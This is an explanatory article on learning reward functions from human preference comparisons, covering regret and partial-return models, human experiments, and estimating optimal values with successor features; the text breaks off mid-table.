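# Learning rewards from preferences with a fixed set of policies: how values are estimated and where the estimates fail

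## The problem: learning a reward from comparisons of behaviour

Preference-based reward learning is a family of machine learning methods for working out what people want from the choices they make. A person watches two short clips of behaviour, such as a simulated robot moving, and picks the better one. After many such choices, an algorithm fits a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to every step of behaviour, so that the clips people preferred tend to score higher. The system then trains itself to earn as much of that reward as it can. It is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers also use to fine-tune language models such as ChatGPT.

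People can often recognise good behaviour that they could neither demonstrate nor describe in a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. A programmer can write a simple reward for the task by hand, but the robot will often maximise it without doing what anyone wanted. Asking a person to score every step would avoid this but take too much of their time, because such systems may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. A fitted reward function does the scoring in the person's place for nearly all of that time.

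One branch of this work assumes that people judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. An algorithm built on that assumption needs the best achievable result under every reward function it tries. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimate this result from a fixed set of policies computed before reward learning begins (*Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, 2022; published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2024). The estimates are inaccurate when no policy in the set does well under the reward function being tried.

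### States, policies and values

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process. At each step an agent in state s takes an action a and moves to a next state s′, whose probability depends only on s and a. The reward function assigns a number r(s, a, s′) to that transition.

Knox and colleagues used a delivery van on a grid in their experiments. The state is the van's cell, and the four actions move it one cell up, down, left or right. The episode ends when the van reaches its destination, for a reward of +50, or hits a sheep, for a reward of −50. Any other move gives −1 on ordinary road and −2 on brick, with 1 added if the cell contains a coin and 1 subtracted if it contains a roadblock.

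A much smaller grid is enough to illustrate the definitions. It is a street of five cells, with a sheep at the left end, the destination at the right end and three cells of ordinary road between them, numbered 1 to 3 from the left. The van can drive left or right.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Always drive right" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin at every step". The return is the total reward that the van collects from some moment onwards. Two quantities describe how good a policy π is:

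V^π(s) = the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, when the van starts in s and follows π

Q^π(s, a) = the expected value of r(s, a, s′) + γV^π(s′), when the van first takes action a and follows π afterwards

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. Driving right all the way from cell 1 gives rewards of −1, −1 and 50, which add up to 48 with γ = 1 and 38.6 with γ = 0.9. Knox and colleagues mostly leave rewards undiscounted (γ = 1), and the sums below are also undiscounted. When they compute values, however, they use γ = 0.999, because a van that shuttles back and forth forever gets −1 on every move and so has an undiscounted value of minus infinity. Using 0.999 keeps that value finite and hardly changes the value of a policy that finishes quickly.

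From cell 2, the coin-tossing van has a value of −3, since it hits the sheep as often as it makes the delivery and wastes moves along the way. If it drives right once before it starts tossing, the expected return rises to 22. Always driving right gives 49, and no policy gives more, so 49 is the optimal value of cell 2, written V*(2). Similarly, Q*(s, a) is the highest expected return the van can get from state s if it takes action a now and acts as well as possible from then on. An optimal policy achieves V* in every state.

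Subtracting one from the other gives the optimal advantage:

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

The optimal advantage is never positive, because no action can beat the best one. Driving right from cell 2 has an optimal advantage of 0, because it is the best action there. Driving left gives a reward of −1 and puts the van in cell 1, where the optimal value is 48, so Q* is 47. Its optimal advantage is −2, because the van wastes one move and needs another to undo it. Driving left from cell 1, into the sheep, has an optimal advantage of −98.

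### From labels to a reward function

People compare segments, which are short stretches of states and actions. Knox and colleagues showed people segments of three moves; the clips that Christiano and colleagues used ran for one to two seconds, and people took three to five seconds to answer. Each answer adds the two segments, σ₁ and σ₂, and a label μ to a preference dataset. The label is (1, 0) if the person preferred σ₁, (0, 1) if the person preferred σ₂, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. Both teams also let people say that they could not compare the two, and left those pairs out. The segments carry no reward information. Christiano and colleagues found that people give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, which is a reason to ask for comparisons even though a score out of ten would hold more information.

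To get from labels to a reward function, one supposes that the person has some hidden reward function in mind and that the labels arise from it, with some noise. A preference model makes this precise. It is a formula for the probability that a person prefers one segment to another, given a reward function. The usual formula gives each segment a score f and puts the difference between the scores through the logistic function:

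P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[f(σ₁) − f(σ₂)]))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a wide gap gives near certainty. This is called the Bradley–Terry model. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other.

Fitting then means searching for the reward function under which the observed labels are most probable. In practice the algorithm minimises the cross-entropy loss, summed over the dataset:

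loss = −Σ [μ₁ log P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) + μ₂ log P(σ₂ preferred to σ₁)]

For example, two segments of one move each might both start in cell 2 of the street, with the van driving right in one and left in the other. If people score a segment by its optimal advantage, the scores are 0 and −2. The difference is 2, so the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or 0.88, that a person prefers the segment where the van drives right. This entry adds −log 0.88 = 0.13 to the loss if the person chooses that segment, and 2.13 if they choose the other. A model that always assigned a probability of 0.5 would add 0.69 to the loss either way.

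Multiplying every reward by ten would leave the best route unchanged but increase the difference to 20, and the formula would then give a probability close to zero for choosing the wrong segment. So the overall size of the fitted rewards also reflects how consistently people choose.

Knox and colleagues write the reward function as a weighted sum of reward features, which are measured quantities of a transition, such as whether the van hits a sheep. The delivery task has six features, so choosing a candidate reward function means choosing six weights. An optimiser starts with some candidate, works out which small change to the weights would lower the loss, makes that change and repeats. Christiano and colleagues do the same with a neural network in place of the weighted sum. As recently as 2026, *To Go Far, Go Together* used the same logistic formula and loss to fit a separate reward function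 for each person.

### Why the best possible behaviour comes into it

Computing the loss requires a choice of the score f. If f is the partial return, the sum of the rewards within the segment, the algorithm needs only the candidate reward function. If people instead judge a segment by its regret, the total by which its actions fall short of optimal ones, then f is the sum of the optimal advantages. The algorithm then needs V* and Q* for the candidate it is currently trying, since the true reward function is hidden.

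Changing a single weight can change these values everywhere. Suppose the optimiser tries a candidate in which hitting the sheep earns 60 and nothing else changes. The best plan from every cell is now to turn left and run the sheep over. V*(2) rises from 49 to 59, and the optimal advantage in cell 2 is now −2 for driving right and 0 for driving left. The predicted probability that a person prefers the van that drives right falls from 0.88 to 0.12. If a person did prefer that van, their choice is evidence against the candidate, even though neither clip shows a sheep.

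To get that evidence, the algorithm has to solve the whole task again under the new weights. The standard method for a small grid is value iteration. It starts with a guess at the value of every cell, then replaces each guess with the highest total any action gives, where the total is the immediate reward plus the current guess for the next cell. It repeats these sweeps over the grid until the values settle. The destination's effect spreads one cell per sweep, so distant cells take longer to reach their correct values. On a grid of 100 cells, a computer can do all this quickly, even thousands of times over.

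Larger tasks take much longer to solve. When Christiano and colleagues trained a system to play an Atari game, a single run took about a day. Knox and colleagues fitted their regret-based rewards on the grid with 5,000 passes over the data. If each pass required a new day-long run, the fitting would take more than thirteen years. This rough estimate is too pessimistic, because neighbouring candidate rewards have similar solutions and each run could start from the previous one. Even so, hardly anyone would do a full reinforcement-learning run at every step of a fitting procedure if they could avoid it.

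The difficulty is older than preference learning. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations of good behaviour, has the same nested loop in its basic form, and much of the research in that field has aimed to reduce the computation in the inner loop. Knox and colleagues take this as grounds for optimism about their own method. To avoid what they call "expensive repeated evaluation", they solve the task beforehand for a collection of made-up reward functions and keep the resulting policies. They also store each policy's successor features, running totals that let them re-score the policy under any new weights with little computation. During fitting, they use the best score in the collection in place of the optimal value. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) still use this estimator whenever they learn from regret in *Influencing Humans to Conform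 to Preference Models for RLHF*.

### Two uses of a fixed set of policies

Reward learning can use a fixed set of policies at two points, which are easy to confuse. The algorithm uses the policy set just described only to estimate optimal values while it fits the reward. The behaviour policies generated the segments that people compared, before anyone labelled them. The two sets may overlap, but they don't have to.

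The street example shows the effect of a poor policy set. Suppose the set contains only the policy "always drive right", and the optimiser tries the two candidates again.

| Reward for hitting the sheep | Source of the values | Value of cell 2 | Value of driving left from cell 2 | Value of driving right from cell 2 | Probability that a person prefers "right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | exact solution | 49 | 47 | 49 | 0.88 |
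| +60 | exact solution | 59 | 59 | 57 | 0.12 |
| +60 | "always drive right" only | 49 | 47 | 49 | 0.88 |

The stored policy never meets the sheep after leaving cell 2, so its score there is the same whatever the sheep is worth. The estimate of the optimal value is therefore 10 too low, and the two candidates now predict the same answer with the same confidence. As a result, the estimator cannot use the person's label as evidence against the sheep-hunting candidate, although the label is good evidence. Adding one policy that drives left would fix this, whereas even a thousand more labels on the same pair of segments would not.

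Poor behaviour policies cause a separate problem, because their clips can leave out events whose rewards matter. Suppose now that every clip comes from a van that always drives right, and that the algorithm scores segments by partial return, so it needs no optimal values and no policy set. No clip shows the van hitting the sheep, so the reward for that collision never enters any score, and the data fit a value of −50 exactly as well as a value of +500. If the fitted function gives the collision a high reward, a van later trained on it will head for the sheep. To prevent this, the algorithm needed a clip of a collision and a person's opinion of it. Exact knowledge of V* and Q* would not have helped, because the algorithm does not use them.

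How much this second danger matters depends on where the clips come from. Christiano and colleagues took theirs from the agent's current policy, which changed as the fitted reward improved. Under their scheme, a van that began to chase sheep would soon produce clips of the chase, and people could mark them down. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) studies the offline setting, where the algorithm receives a fixed set of recorded behaviour with labels on some of its segments. The agent cannot try anything new, so any gaps in the recordings remain.

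Knox and colleagues took none of the segments they compared from the policy set. For their tests with computer-generated labels, they built each segment from a random starting cell and three random actions. For the clips that people judged, they listed every possible three-move segment on the grid, which gave nearly 30 million pairs, and sampled from those. The resulting behaviour ranged far more widely over the grid than recordings of a few competent vans would have. Their experiments therefore test how well the policy set estimates optimal values, and provide much less evidence about learning from a narrow range of behaviour.

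## Deciding what people's preferences measure

An algorithm needs a set of policies only if it scores segments by regret. When Knox and colleagues proposed regret in 2022, nearly everyone used partial return. Regret takes more computation, which is worthwhile if people judge behaviour by regret or if preferences based on regret give the algorithm more information about the reward function. Knox and colleagues offer evidence for both.

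### Two ways to score a segment

A segment σ starts in state s₀ and ends in state sₙ after n moves, which earn the rewards r₀, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁. The partial-return model scores the segment only by the sum r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁, which leaves out how good the start and end states are. Knox and colleagues illustrate this with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car heads for the wall and the clip stops just before the crash. In the second, the car is likely to crash at the start but escapes with a scrape. The partial-return model scores the first clip higher because the scrape lowers the second clip's reward, while the penalty for the crash would come after the first clip ends.

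Regret takes both ends of the segment into account. Suppose first that moves involve no chance. Before a move, the best total still available is V*(sₜ). After it, the agent has collected rₜ and can still get V*(sₜ₊₁). The regret of the move is the difference:

regret of one move = V*(sₜ) − [rₜ + V*(sₜ₊₁)]

Over a whole segment, the value of each state in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. These cancel, which leaves

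regret(σ) = V*(s₀) − [partial return(σ) + V*(sₙ)]

Suppose an agent on a grid gets a reward of −1 for each move until it reaches a goal, and a person compares two clips of two moves, both starting five cells from the goal. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model gives each a probability of 0.5 of being preferred. In the first clip, the agent moves two cells closer to the goal. The best possible return is −5 from the start of the clip and −3 from the end, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. In the second clip, the agent moves two cells further away, so the best possible return from the end is −7 and the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻⁴), or about 0.98, that the person prefers the first clip.

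The same thing happens in chess, Go or football, where the only reward comes at the end of the game. Partial return is the same for a good move and a blunder unless the segment includes the final result. The two models agree when both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the episode, again assuming no randomness. The starting values are then equal and the final values are zero, so only the partial returns can differ.

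Chance complicates the formula, because an agent can make the right decision and be unlucky. In one example from Knox and colleagues, an agent can play safe and get 0, or take a gamble that wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so it is the best action and V* is 0.5. The formula above gives a regret of 0.5 for playing safe and 10.5 for gambling and losing, even though gambling was the better decision.

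The remedy is to take luck out of the calculation. The luck in a move is the amount by which it turned out better than expected:

luck = [rₜ + V*(sₜ₊₁)] − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)

Adding this to the regret of the move cancels the part that depends on the outcome. What remains is V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ), which is the negated optimal advantage. The general definition is therefore

regret(σ) = the sum over the segment of [V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)]

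Gambling now has a regret of 0 whether it wins or loses, and playing safe has a regret of 0.5. In tasks without chance, luck is always zero and the two formulas agree. With a discount factor γ, the term for step t is also multiplied by γᵗ. The regret model uses the negated regret as the score f in the logistic formula.

### What unlimited answers would reveal

One way to compare the two models is to ask how much one could learn from people who followed each perfectly. Suppose a preference model labels every possible pair of segments of a given length infinitely many times. An algorithm then searches for the reward function and discount factor that best fit these labels under the same model. The preference model is identifiable if, for every task and segment length, every best fit has the same set of optimal policies as the true reward function, even if the fitted rewards differ from the true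 ones.

Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model is identifiable. With unlimited labels, the best fit reproduces every choice probability exactly. In each pair, the model gives the segment with less regret a probability above one half, so the fitted and true reward functions rank all segments in the same order. Regret is zero when every action in a segment is optimal and positive otherwise, so the segments at the top of the ranking are optimal under both reward functions. An action is optimal in a state exactly when some optimal segment contains it there. The two reward functions therefore have the same optimal actions in every state and the same optimal policies, which are those that use only these actions.

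The proof works for any rule that favours lower regret and splits ties evenly, including the logistic formula and rules with no noise. It requires the exact regret under every candidate reward function, so the guarantee does not carry over to estimates from an arbitrary policy set, as the one-policy set in the street example showed.

Partial return has no such guarantee. Knox and colleagues give three kinds of counterexample, one of which is the gamble. Suppose people always choose the segment with the higher partial return. With a prize of 11, they prefer winning the gamble to playing safe, and playing safe to losing. They would give the same answers if the prize were 9, although the gamble would then be worth −0.5 on average and playing safe would be the better choice. No number of answers can therefore show whether the prize is 11 or 9. Under the regret model, the answers differ. People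 prefer both outcomes of the gamble to playing safe when the prize is 11, and prefer playing safe to both when it is 9.

Noise would in theory solve this problem for partial return, because the logistic formula makes the frequency of mistakes depend on the size of the rewards. People would choose playing safe over a win about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize were 11, and about once in 8,100 if it were 9. Hardly any real dataset could show that difference. Relying on noise in this way, which Knox and colleagues call "an undesirable crutch", would also be odd, since noise is usually included to allow for human error.

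Partial return can also fail without any gambling. Suppose an agent can end an episode at once for a reward of −10, or finish properly in two moves with a reward of −4 each. Finishing properly is better, since its total is −8. If each move's reward were −6, the total would be −12 and quitting would be better. But someone who compares single moves without noise ranks quitting last in both cases, since −10 is lower than either −4 or −6.

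Another counterexample arises when episodes can vary in length. Adding 2 to every reward in the street example gives an ordinary move a reward of 1 instead of −1, so the van should now shuttle back and forth forever instead of making the delivery. However, the partial return of every three-move segment rises by 6, so the difference between any two of them stays the same. The partial-return model therefore makes identical predictions under both sets of rewards, with or without noise. The regret model's predictions differ because shuttling has regret under the original rewards but none under the new ones.

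All the solutions to this problem rely on outside assumptions. Christiano and colleagues normalised the rewards and gave episodes a fixed length. Knox and colleagues set the reward after the end of an episode to zero and included some segments that end early. A segment that ends after one move gains 2 from the change, while a full one gains 6, so comparing them reveals the shift. This assumes people place no value on the time after an episode ends. Someone who thinks the van could go on to another paid delivery might disagree.

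In the last counterexample, the discount factor γ is unknown and each segment has only one step. Suppose an agent can take 5 now, or get nothing now and 10 one step later. With γ = 0.9, waiting is worth 9, so it is the better choice. With γ = 0.4, it is worth only 4. The partial return of a one-step segment is just its immediate reward, so people who judge by it give the same answers in both cases. The regret of a single step does depend on γ, through the value of the next state. One-step segments are common in practice. Knox and colleagues point out that the best-known uses of preference learning, in fine-tuning language models, had one-step segments.

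### How people judged the delivery van

These results assume that people follow the model in question. To find out what people do, Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. The instructions described the rewards of the delivery task as amounts of money. Participants drove the van on practice maps that each taught one or two rules, then did two episodes on the real map. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments.

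The researchers discarded the answers of 58 people who scored below 4.5 out of 7 on a test of the rules, and of 35 others who had preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. This left 50 people and 1,812 preferences, covering 1,245 different pairs. The results therefore describe about a third of the recruits, those who understood the task best. The researchers also deliberately included many pairs on which the two models predict opposite choices, and later added some with early endings to help the partial-return model. A random sample of pairs might show a different gap between the models.

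If people judged segments only by partial return, the values of the start and end states would make no further difference. Knox and colleagues tested this on pairs with the same difference in partial return and found that people still tended to choose the segment in which the value of the van's state increased more. The rank correlation was at least 0.3 in both groups of pairs that were large and varied enough to test (p < 0.0001).

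They then used the cross-entropy loss to measure how well each model predicted the answers. They fitted each model to nine tenths of the data, tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every tenth had been used for testing. Since the researchers had taught people the true reward function, they could use it directly and fit only its overall scale. The comparison therefore tests the preference models without the added difficulty of learning a reward function.

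| Preference model | Mean test loss | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 0.54 |
| Regret | 0.573 | 0.56 |
| Three fitted weights | 0.548 | 0.58 |

The last column converts each loss to a probability (a geometric mean). No model comes close to predicting every answer, partly because people could answer "same", and each such answer adds at least 0.693 to the loss whatever the model predicts. The advantage of regret over partial return is still substantial. Over 1,812 answers, a difference of 0.047 per answer makes the whole dataset about 10³⁷ times as probable under the regret model as under the partial return model.

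The model in the last row gives separate weights to the three parts of the regret formula:

f(σ) = w₁V*(s₀) + w₂ × partial return(σ) + w₃V*(sₙ)

Partial return corresponds to the weights (0, 1, 0) and regret to (−1, 1, 1). The fitted weights, scaled so that the largest is 1, were −0.53, 1.0 and 0.94. People gave the end of a segment nearly as much importance as the regret model predicts, but gave the start only about half as much as predicted. They seem to have cared more about where the van ended up than about the opportunities it had at the beginning. This discrepancy disappears if both segments start in the same state, because the starting values cancel. Choosing such pairs is therefore an easy way to make the regret model fit better.

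Knox and colleagues also tried adding a constant probability that people answer at random, which Christiano and colleagues had set at 10%. Adding this probability did not improve any of the losses.

### Can people judge regret?

A person needs some idea of the best behaviour to judge how far a clip falls short of it. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that assuming this is less realistic when people know less about the task. They reply that learning from demonstrations often makes a similar assumption, that people can demonstrate nearly optimal behaviour. They also designed the delivery grid so that bad moves are easy to spot but the best route is hard to work out from most cells. The regret model still predicted people's answers better.

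That is good evidence that people needn't calculate V* to answer roughly in line with it. But these people had instructions, practice and a test, and the grid had only 100 cells. We can infer little from the result about tasks in which a system knows much more than the people who judge it.

People may also judge outcomes where the regret model assumes that they judge decisions. Buying a lottery ticket is usually a bad decision, but someone who sees a clip of a winning ticket might well prefer it to a clip of someone who keeps their money. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can answer in either way, depending on their training and on the interface. For people who judge outcomes, they suggest using the first regret formula, which leaves luck in, even when chance plays a part. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treat this as a separate preference model and call its score the change in expected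 return:

change in expected return(σ) = partial return(σ) + V*(sₙ) − V*(s₀)

This score still requires optimal values, and it no longer guarantees identifiability. In the gamble, it ranks winning first, playing safe second and losing last, whether the prize is 11 or 9. The delivery grid involves no chance, so we can't tell from the 1,812 preferences whether people were judging decisions or outcomes.

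### Mistaken beliefs about what comes next

A person can also be wrong about how the world works. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a robot that should reach a treasure quickly and gets a reward of −1 for each move. In one clip, it moves towards the left edge of a grid, for a total reward of −1. In another, it moves towards the treasure, for a total of −2. Someone who believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right may prefer the first clip as a shortcut. Suppose that the grid has a wall on the left and that the algorithm knows this. If the algorithm assumes that people judge by regret, it can explain the choice only by inferring a high reward on the left. A robot trained on that reward will drive into the wall, although the person only wanted it to get the treasure.

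Marklund and Van Roy propose a different score, the bootstrapped return:

bootstrapped return(σ) = partial return(σ) + V(sₙ)

Here V is the person's own estimate of the reward still to come, which may be wrong. The algorithm fits V and the reward function together from the same answers. In the treasure example, the person's mistake appears as a high V at the left edge, and the reward function can remain correct. Comparisons between segments that end in the same state are especially informative about the reward, because V cancels out.

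A large practical advantage of this is that the algorithm needs no policy set. It fits V as a separate set of numbers, so it never has to find the best behaviour under each candidate reward function.

Marklund and Van Roy support the proposal with a theorem. It assumes that some reward function captures how the person ranks complete futures, which go on forever. It also assumes that the person compares clips by imagining how each would continue, and prefers the clip with the better imagined future. The person may have false beliefs about the environment, but the starting point must not affect how often the imagined agent visits each state in the long run. Under these assumptions, some pair of functions r and V reproduces the person's choices between clips, and in any such pair r ranks complete futures as the person does.

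The first half of the proof constructs such a pair. It starts with a reward function that matches the person's ranking of complete futures, and subtracts the long-run average reward of the imagined future from every reward. The remaining total is finite. It equals the adjusted rewards within the clip plus an adjusted value for the clip's last state, so it is a bootstrapped return. Subtracting the same constant from every reward doesn't change the ranking of futures that all last forever, so the adjusted rewards still express the person's goals. The proof needs the assumption about the long run because the average must be the same for every clip, so the theorem doesn't cover a person who thinks one bad move could trap the robot for good.

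In a simulation on a 25-cell grid, two artificial people wanted a robot to reach the same corner, but one believed that the grid wrapped around. The method recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the error to 0.1, with rewards ranging from 0 to 1. Larger values of V slowed learning considerably, and using only segments with the same final state sped it up. Knox and colleagues had 1,812 human preferences for a grid four times as large, although they needed to fit only six weights. So fitting V separately saves computation but can require much more data.

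Marklund and Van Roy also ask what happens when an algorithm assumes the wrong model. The table shows whether unlimited answers lead to a reward function that matches the person's goals. The tasks go on forever, so adding a constant to every reward causes no problem. In the two rows about regret, the algorithm knows how the environment works.

| How people choose | Algorithm assumes partial return | Algorithm assumes regret | Algorithm assumes bootstrapped return |
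|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | yes | no | yes |
| Regret, with correct beliefs | yes | yes | yes |
| Regret, with mistaken beliefs | no | no | no |
| Bootstrapped return | no | no | yes |

Assuming regret can do harm, as the "no" in the first row indicates. Marklund and Van Roy construct a task with a good state and a bad one. Staying in the good state gives a slightly negative reward. Moving to the bad state gives a reward of 0, but every step spent there gives −1. People who judge single steps by partial return slightly prefer the move. An algorithm that assumes regret therefore ranks moving as the best action in the long run and sends the agent to the bad state.

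Conversely, an algorithm that assumes partial return can go wrong if people take the future into account. A slightly worse action will then look better whenever it appears in clips that end in a promising state, so the reward function the algorithm learns depends on which pairs of clips it happens to show people.

The third row limits the case for bootstrapped return. If people with mistaken beliefs judge by regret, their mistakes affect how they score each action, and no model in the table can separate these mistakes from their goals. The advantage of bootstrapped return therefore depends on how people actually choose, and Marklund and Van Roy tested only simulated people. The human data from the delivery grid fall between the two models. Bootstrapped return with correct values would have the weights (0, 1, 1) and regret has (−1, 1, 1), so they differ only in the weight for the start, and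 the fitted value of that weight was −0.53. Marklund and Van Roy suggest adding a term for the starting state, which would cover both models.

### Changing how people answer

Researchers can also try to make people's answers fit the model instead of looking for a better model of people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this in a series of experiments on the delivery task. They taught all participants the same reward function, then tried to influence how participants used it to compare segments.

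In the first experiment, 39 people saw the partial return of each segment next to the clips, 43 saw the regret, and 42 were in a control group. Each person compared 35 to 50 pairs. Picking the segment with the higher partial return predicted 48.6% of answers in the control group and 75.3% among people who could see the partial returns. Picking the segment with less regret predicted 55.9% of answers in the control group and 75.8% among people who could see the regrets. The experiment shows that people will use such numbers even without being told to. Showing the numbers isn't a practical way to learn a reward function, because calculating them requires that same function.

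In the second experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead trained ten people to compare segments by the "score so far", which is the partial return, and ten others to compare them by the "biggest possible final score". This final score is the partial return plus the optimal value of the last state. It ranks two segments the same way as regret when both start in the same state and nothing depends on chance. People practised on 18 pairs, with feedback on 12 of them, and then compared 50 pairs without help. A further experiment repeated the training but tested people on a new task, with a spaceship and different rewards.

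Another experiment changed only the question on the screen. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", the partial-return group saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the regret group saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

| Intervention | People per group | Answers moved towards partial return? | Answers moved towards regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | 39 to 43 | yes (p < 0.01) | yes (p < 0.01) |
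| Training, same task | 10 | yes (p < 0.01) | yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training, new task | 10 | yes (p < 0.01) | no |
| Changing the question | 9 | yes (p < 0.05) | slightly, not significant |

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that the interventions did more than help people understand the rewards, because better understanding should make answers fit both models better, whereas the answers mainly moved towards the model that each intervention targeted. The small number of people is a more serious concern. The significance tests treat each answer as a separate observation, but in most of the experiments each group's answers came from only nine or ten people. The p-values therefore overstate the evidence that other people would respond in the same way.

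Fatigue may explain why training in regret did not carry over to the spaceship task. People trained in regret rated their difficulty concentrating at an average of 2.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.2 for those trained in partial return. They also rated their ability to work out the score lower, at 4.6 compared with 6.0. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition, without calculating it, but they have not tested this.

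They also tried to separate decisions from outcomes by adding tunnels to the delivery map. A van that enters one tunnel comes out of another at random. Entering a tunnel is a good decision far from the destination and a bad one close to it, wherever the van comes out. One group of ten saw the question about decision-making. Another saw "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which was meant to make people judge by the change in expected return. Neither question moved answers significantly towards its target, and the second moved them significantly towards regret instead. So changing the wording does not yet reliably control whether people judge decisions or outcomes.

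In most of these experiments, the algorithm also learned better reward functions from the influenced answers. Training people to use partial return would avoid the need for optimal values, but the counterexamples to partial return would still apply, and people would have to answer in a way that many of them find less natural. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked people how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, the average on a seven-point scale was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return. In the spaceship task, the regret model fitted the answers of people with no training in either rule better than the partial-return model fitted the answers of people trained in partial return.

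## Estimating optimal values from a fixed set of policies

Knox and colleagues can estimate the optimal values V* and Q* for every candidate reward from the same stored policies, because changing the rewards changes how much each part of the trip is worth but not where a given policy takes the van.

### Three roads from a junction

Suppose the van stands at a junction of three roads. A short road towards the goal takes one plain move and then two brick moves, and a long one takes six plain moves. At the end of either road, one last move takes the van into the goal and earns only the delivery reward. The third road leaves the map after one plain move, which ends the episode without a delivery.

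The policy set contains one policy for each road. If the van has already made the first move down a different road, the policy turns it back, which takes one plain move, and then sends it down the policy's own road. The rewards are −1 for a plain move, −2 for a brick move and 50 for a delivery, with no discounting.

| Policy | Plain moves | Brick moves | Deliveries | Value at the junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
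| Short road | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 − 4 + 50 = 45 |
| Long road | 6 | 0 | 1 | −6 + 50 = 44 |
| Leave | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The three columns of counts don't depend on the rewards. If the reward for a brick move were -3, the short road would be worth 43 and the long road would still be worth 44. We can calculate both values from the table without driving.

### Successor features

The same bookkeeping works for any task in which the reward is a weighted sum of features. Write φ(s, a, s′) for the list of reward features of a transition and w for the list of weights. The reward is their inner product, which means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results:

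r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′) · w

Let φ₀, φ₁, φ₂ and so on be the features of successive moves when the van takes action a in state s and follows policy π afterwards. Its value is then

Q^π(s, a) = the expected value of φ₀ · w + γφ₁ · w + γ²φ₂ · w + …

= (the expected value of φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …) · w

= ψ^π(s, a) · w

The second line moves w outside the expectation, which is allowed because the weights are the same at every step, whatever happens to the van. The quantity in brackets, ψ^π(s, a), is the expected discounted total of each feature. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues named these totals successor features in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Successor features generalise Peter Dayan's 1993 successor representation, which counts expected future visits to each state. In the table above, the successor features of the short-road policy at the junction are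 (1, 2, 1).

A similar list for states comes from averaging over the policy's own choice of action:

ψ^π(s) = the sum over actions of π(a | s) × ψ^π(s, a), so that V^π(s) = ψ^π(s) · w

To compute successor features, one uses the fact that the total from now on is the features of this move plus the discounted total from the next state:

ψ^π(s, a) = the expected value of φ(s, a, s′) + γψ^π(s′)

This is the equation for Q^π with features in place of rewards. Any method that can evaluate a policy can therefore compute its successor features by treating each feature as if it were the reward. The delivery task has six features, so this takes about as much work as evaluating the policy under six reward functions. Afterwards, computing the policy's value in any state under any new weights takes six multiplications and a sum. With a hundred cells and four actions in each, storing ψ^π(s, a) takes at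 most 2,400 numbers per policy, and storing ψ^π(s) takes at most 600 more.

Barreto and colleagues wanted an agent to reuse what it had learned when its goals change but its environment doesn't. For example, an animal may be hungry at some times and thirsty at others, or a factory may make the same goods while their prices change. In reward learning, the candidate weights that the optimiser tries correspond to the changing prices.

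The derivation depends on the reward being a weighted sum of known features. In a small task, giving every possible transition its own feature guarantees this. But Knox and colleagues point out that the learned reward then can't generalise, so an answer about one sheep would give no information about another. When the right features are unknown, they suggest first fitting a neural network under the partial-return model and using the activity of its last hidden layer as the features. They did not need this for the delivery task, where they knew the features exactly. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018), a follow-up to the work on successor features, extends that work's performance guarantees to rewards that are not exact weighted sums of the features.

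### From the best score in the set to the optimum

V*(s) is the highest value that any policy achieves from s, so it is at least as high as the value of each policy in the set, and therefore at least as high as the best of them. The same holds for Q*, where the first action is fixed and the policies differ in what they do next. For a set of policies π₁, …, πₙ:

V*(s) ≥ the highest of V^π₁(s), …, V^πₙ(s)

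Q*(s, a) ≥ the highest of Q^π₁(s, a), …, Q^πₙ(s, a)

Knox and colleagues use the right-hand sides as their estimates, written Ṽ(s) and Q̃(s, a). The difference V*(s) − Ṽ(s) is the value shortfall. Adding policies to the set can reduce the shortfall but never increase it.

If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, correct successor features give the correct value of every policy in the set, whatever the weights. The highest of these values may still be below the optimal value, because the best policy under those weights may not be in the set. If the successor features are inaccurate, the highest estimate may not be a lower bound on the optimal value, because it may come from a policy whose value is overestimated. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) separates the errors caused by inaccurate successor features, by policies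 missing from the set, and by rewards that the features can't express.

In the three-road example, the set of policies is good enough to give the exact optimal values. The next table shows the value of making the first move down each road to the goal and then following each policy.

| Policy followed after the first move | First move on the short road | First move on the long road |
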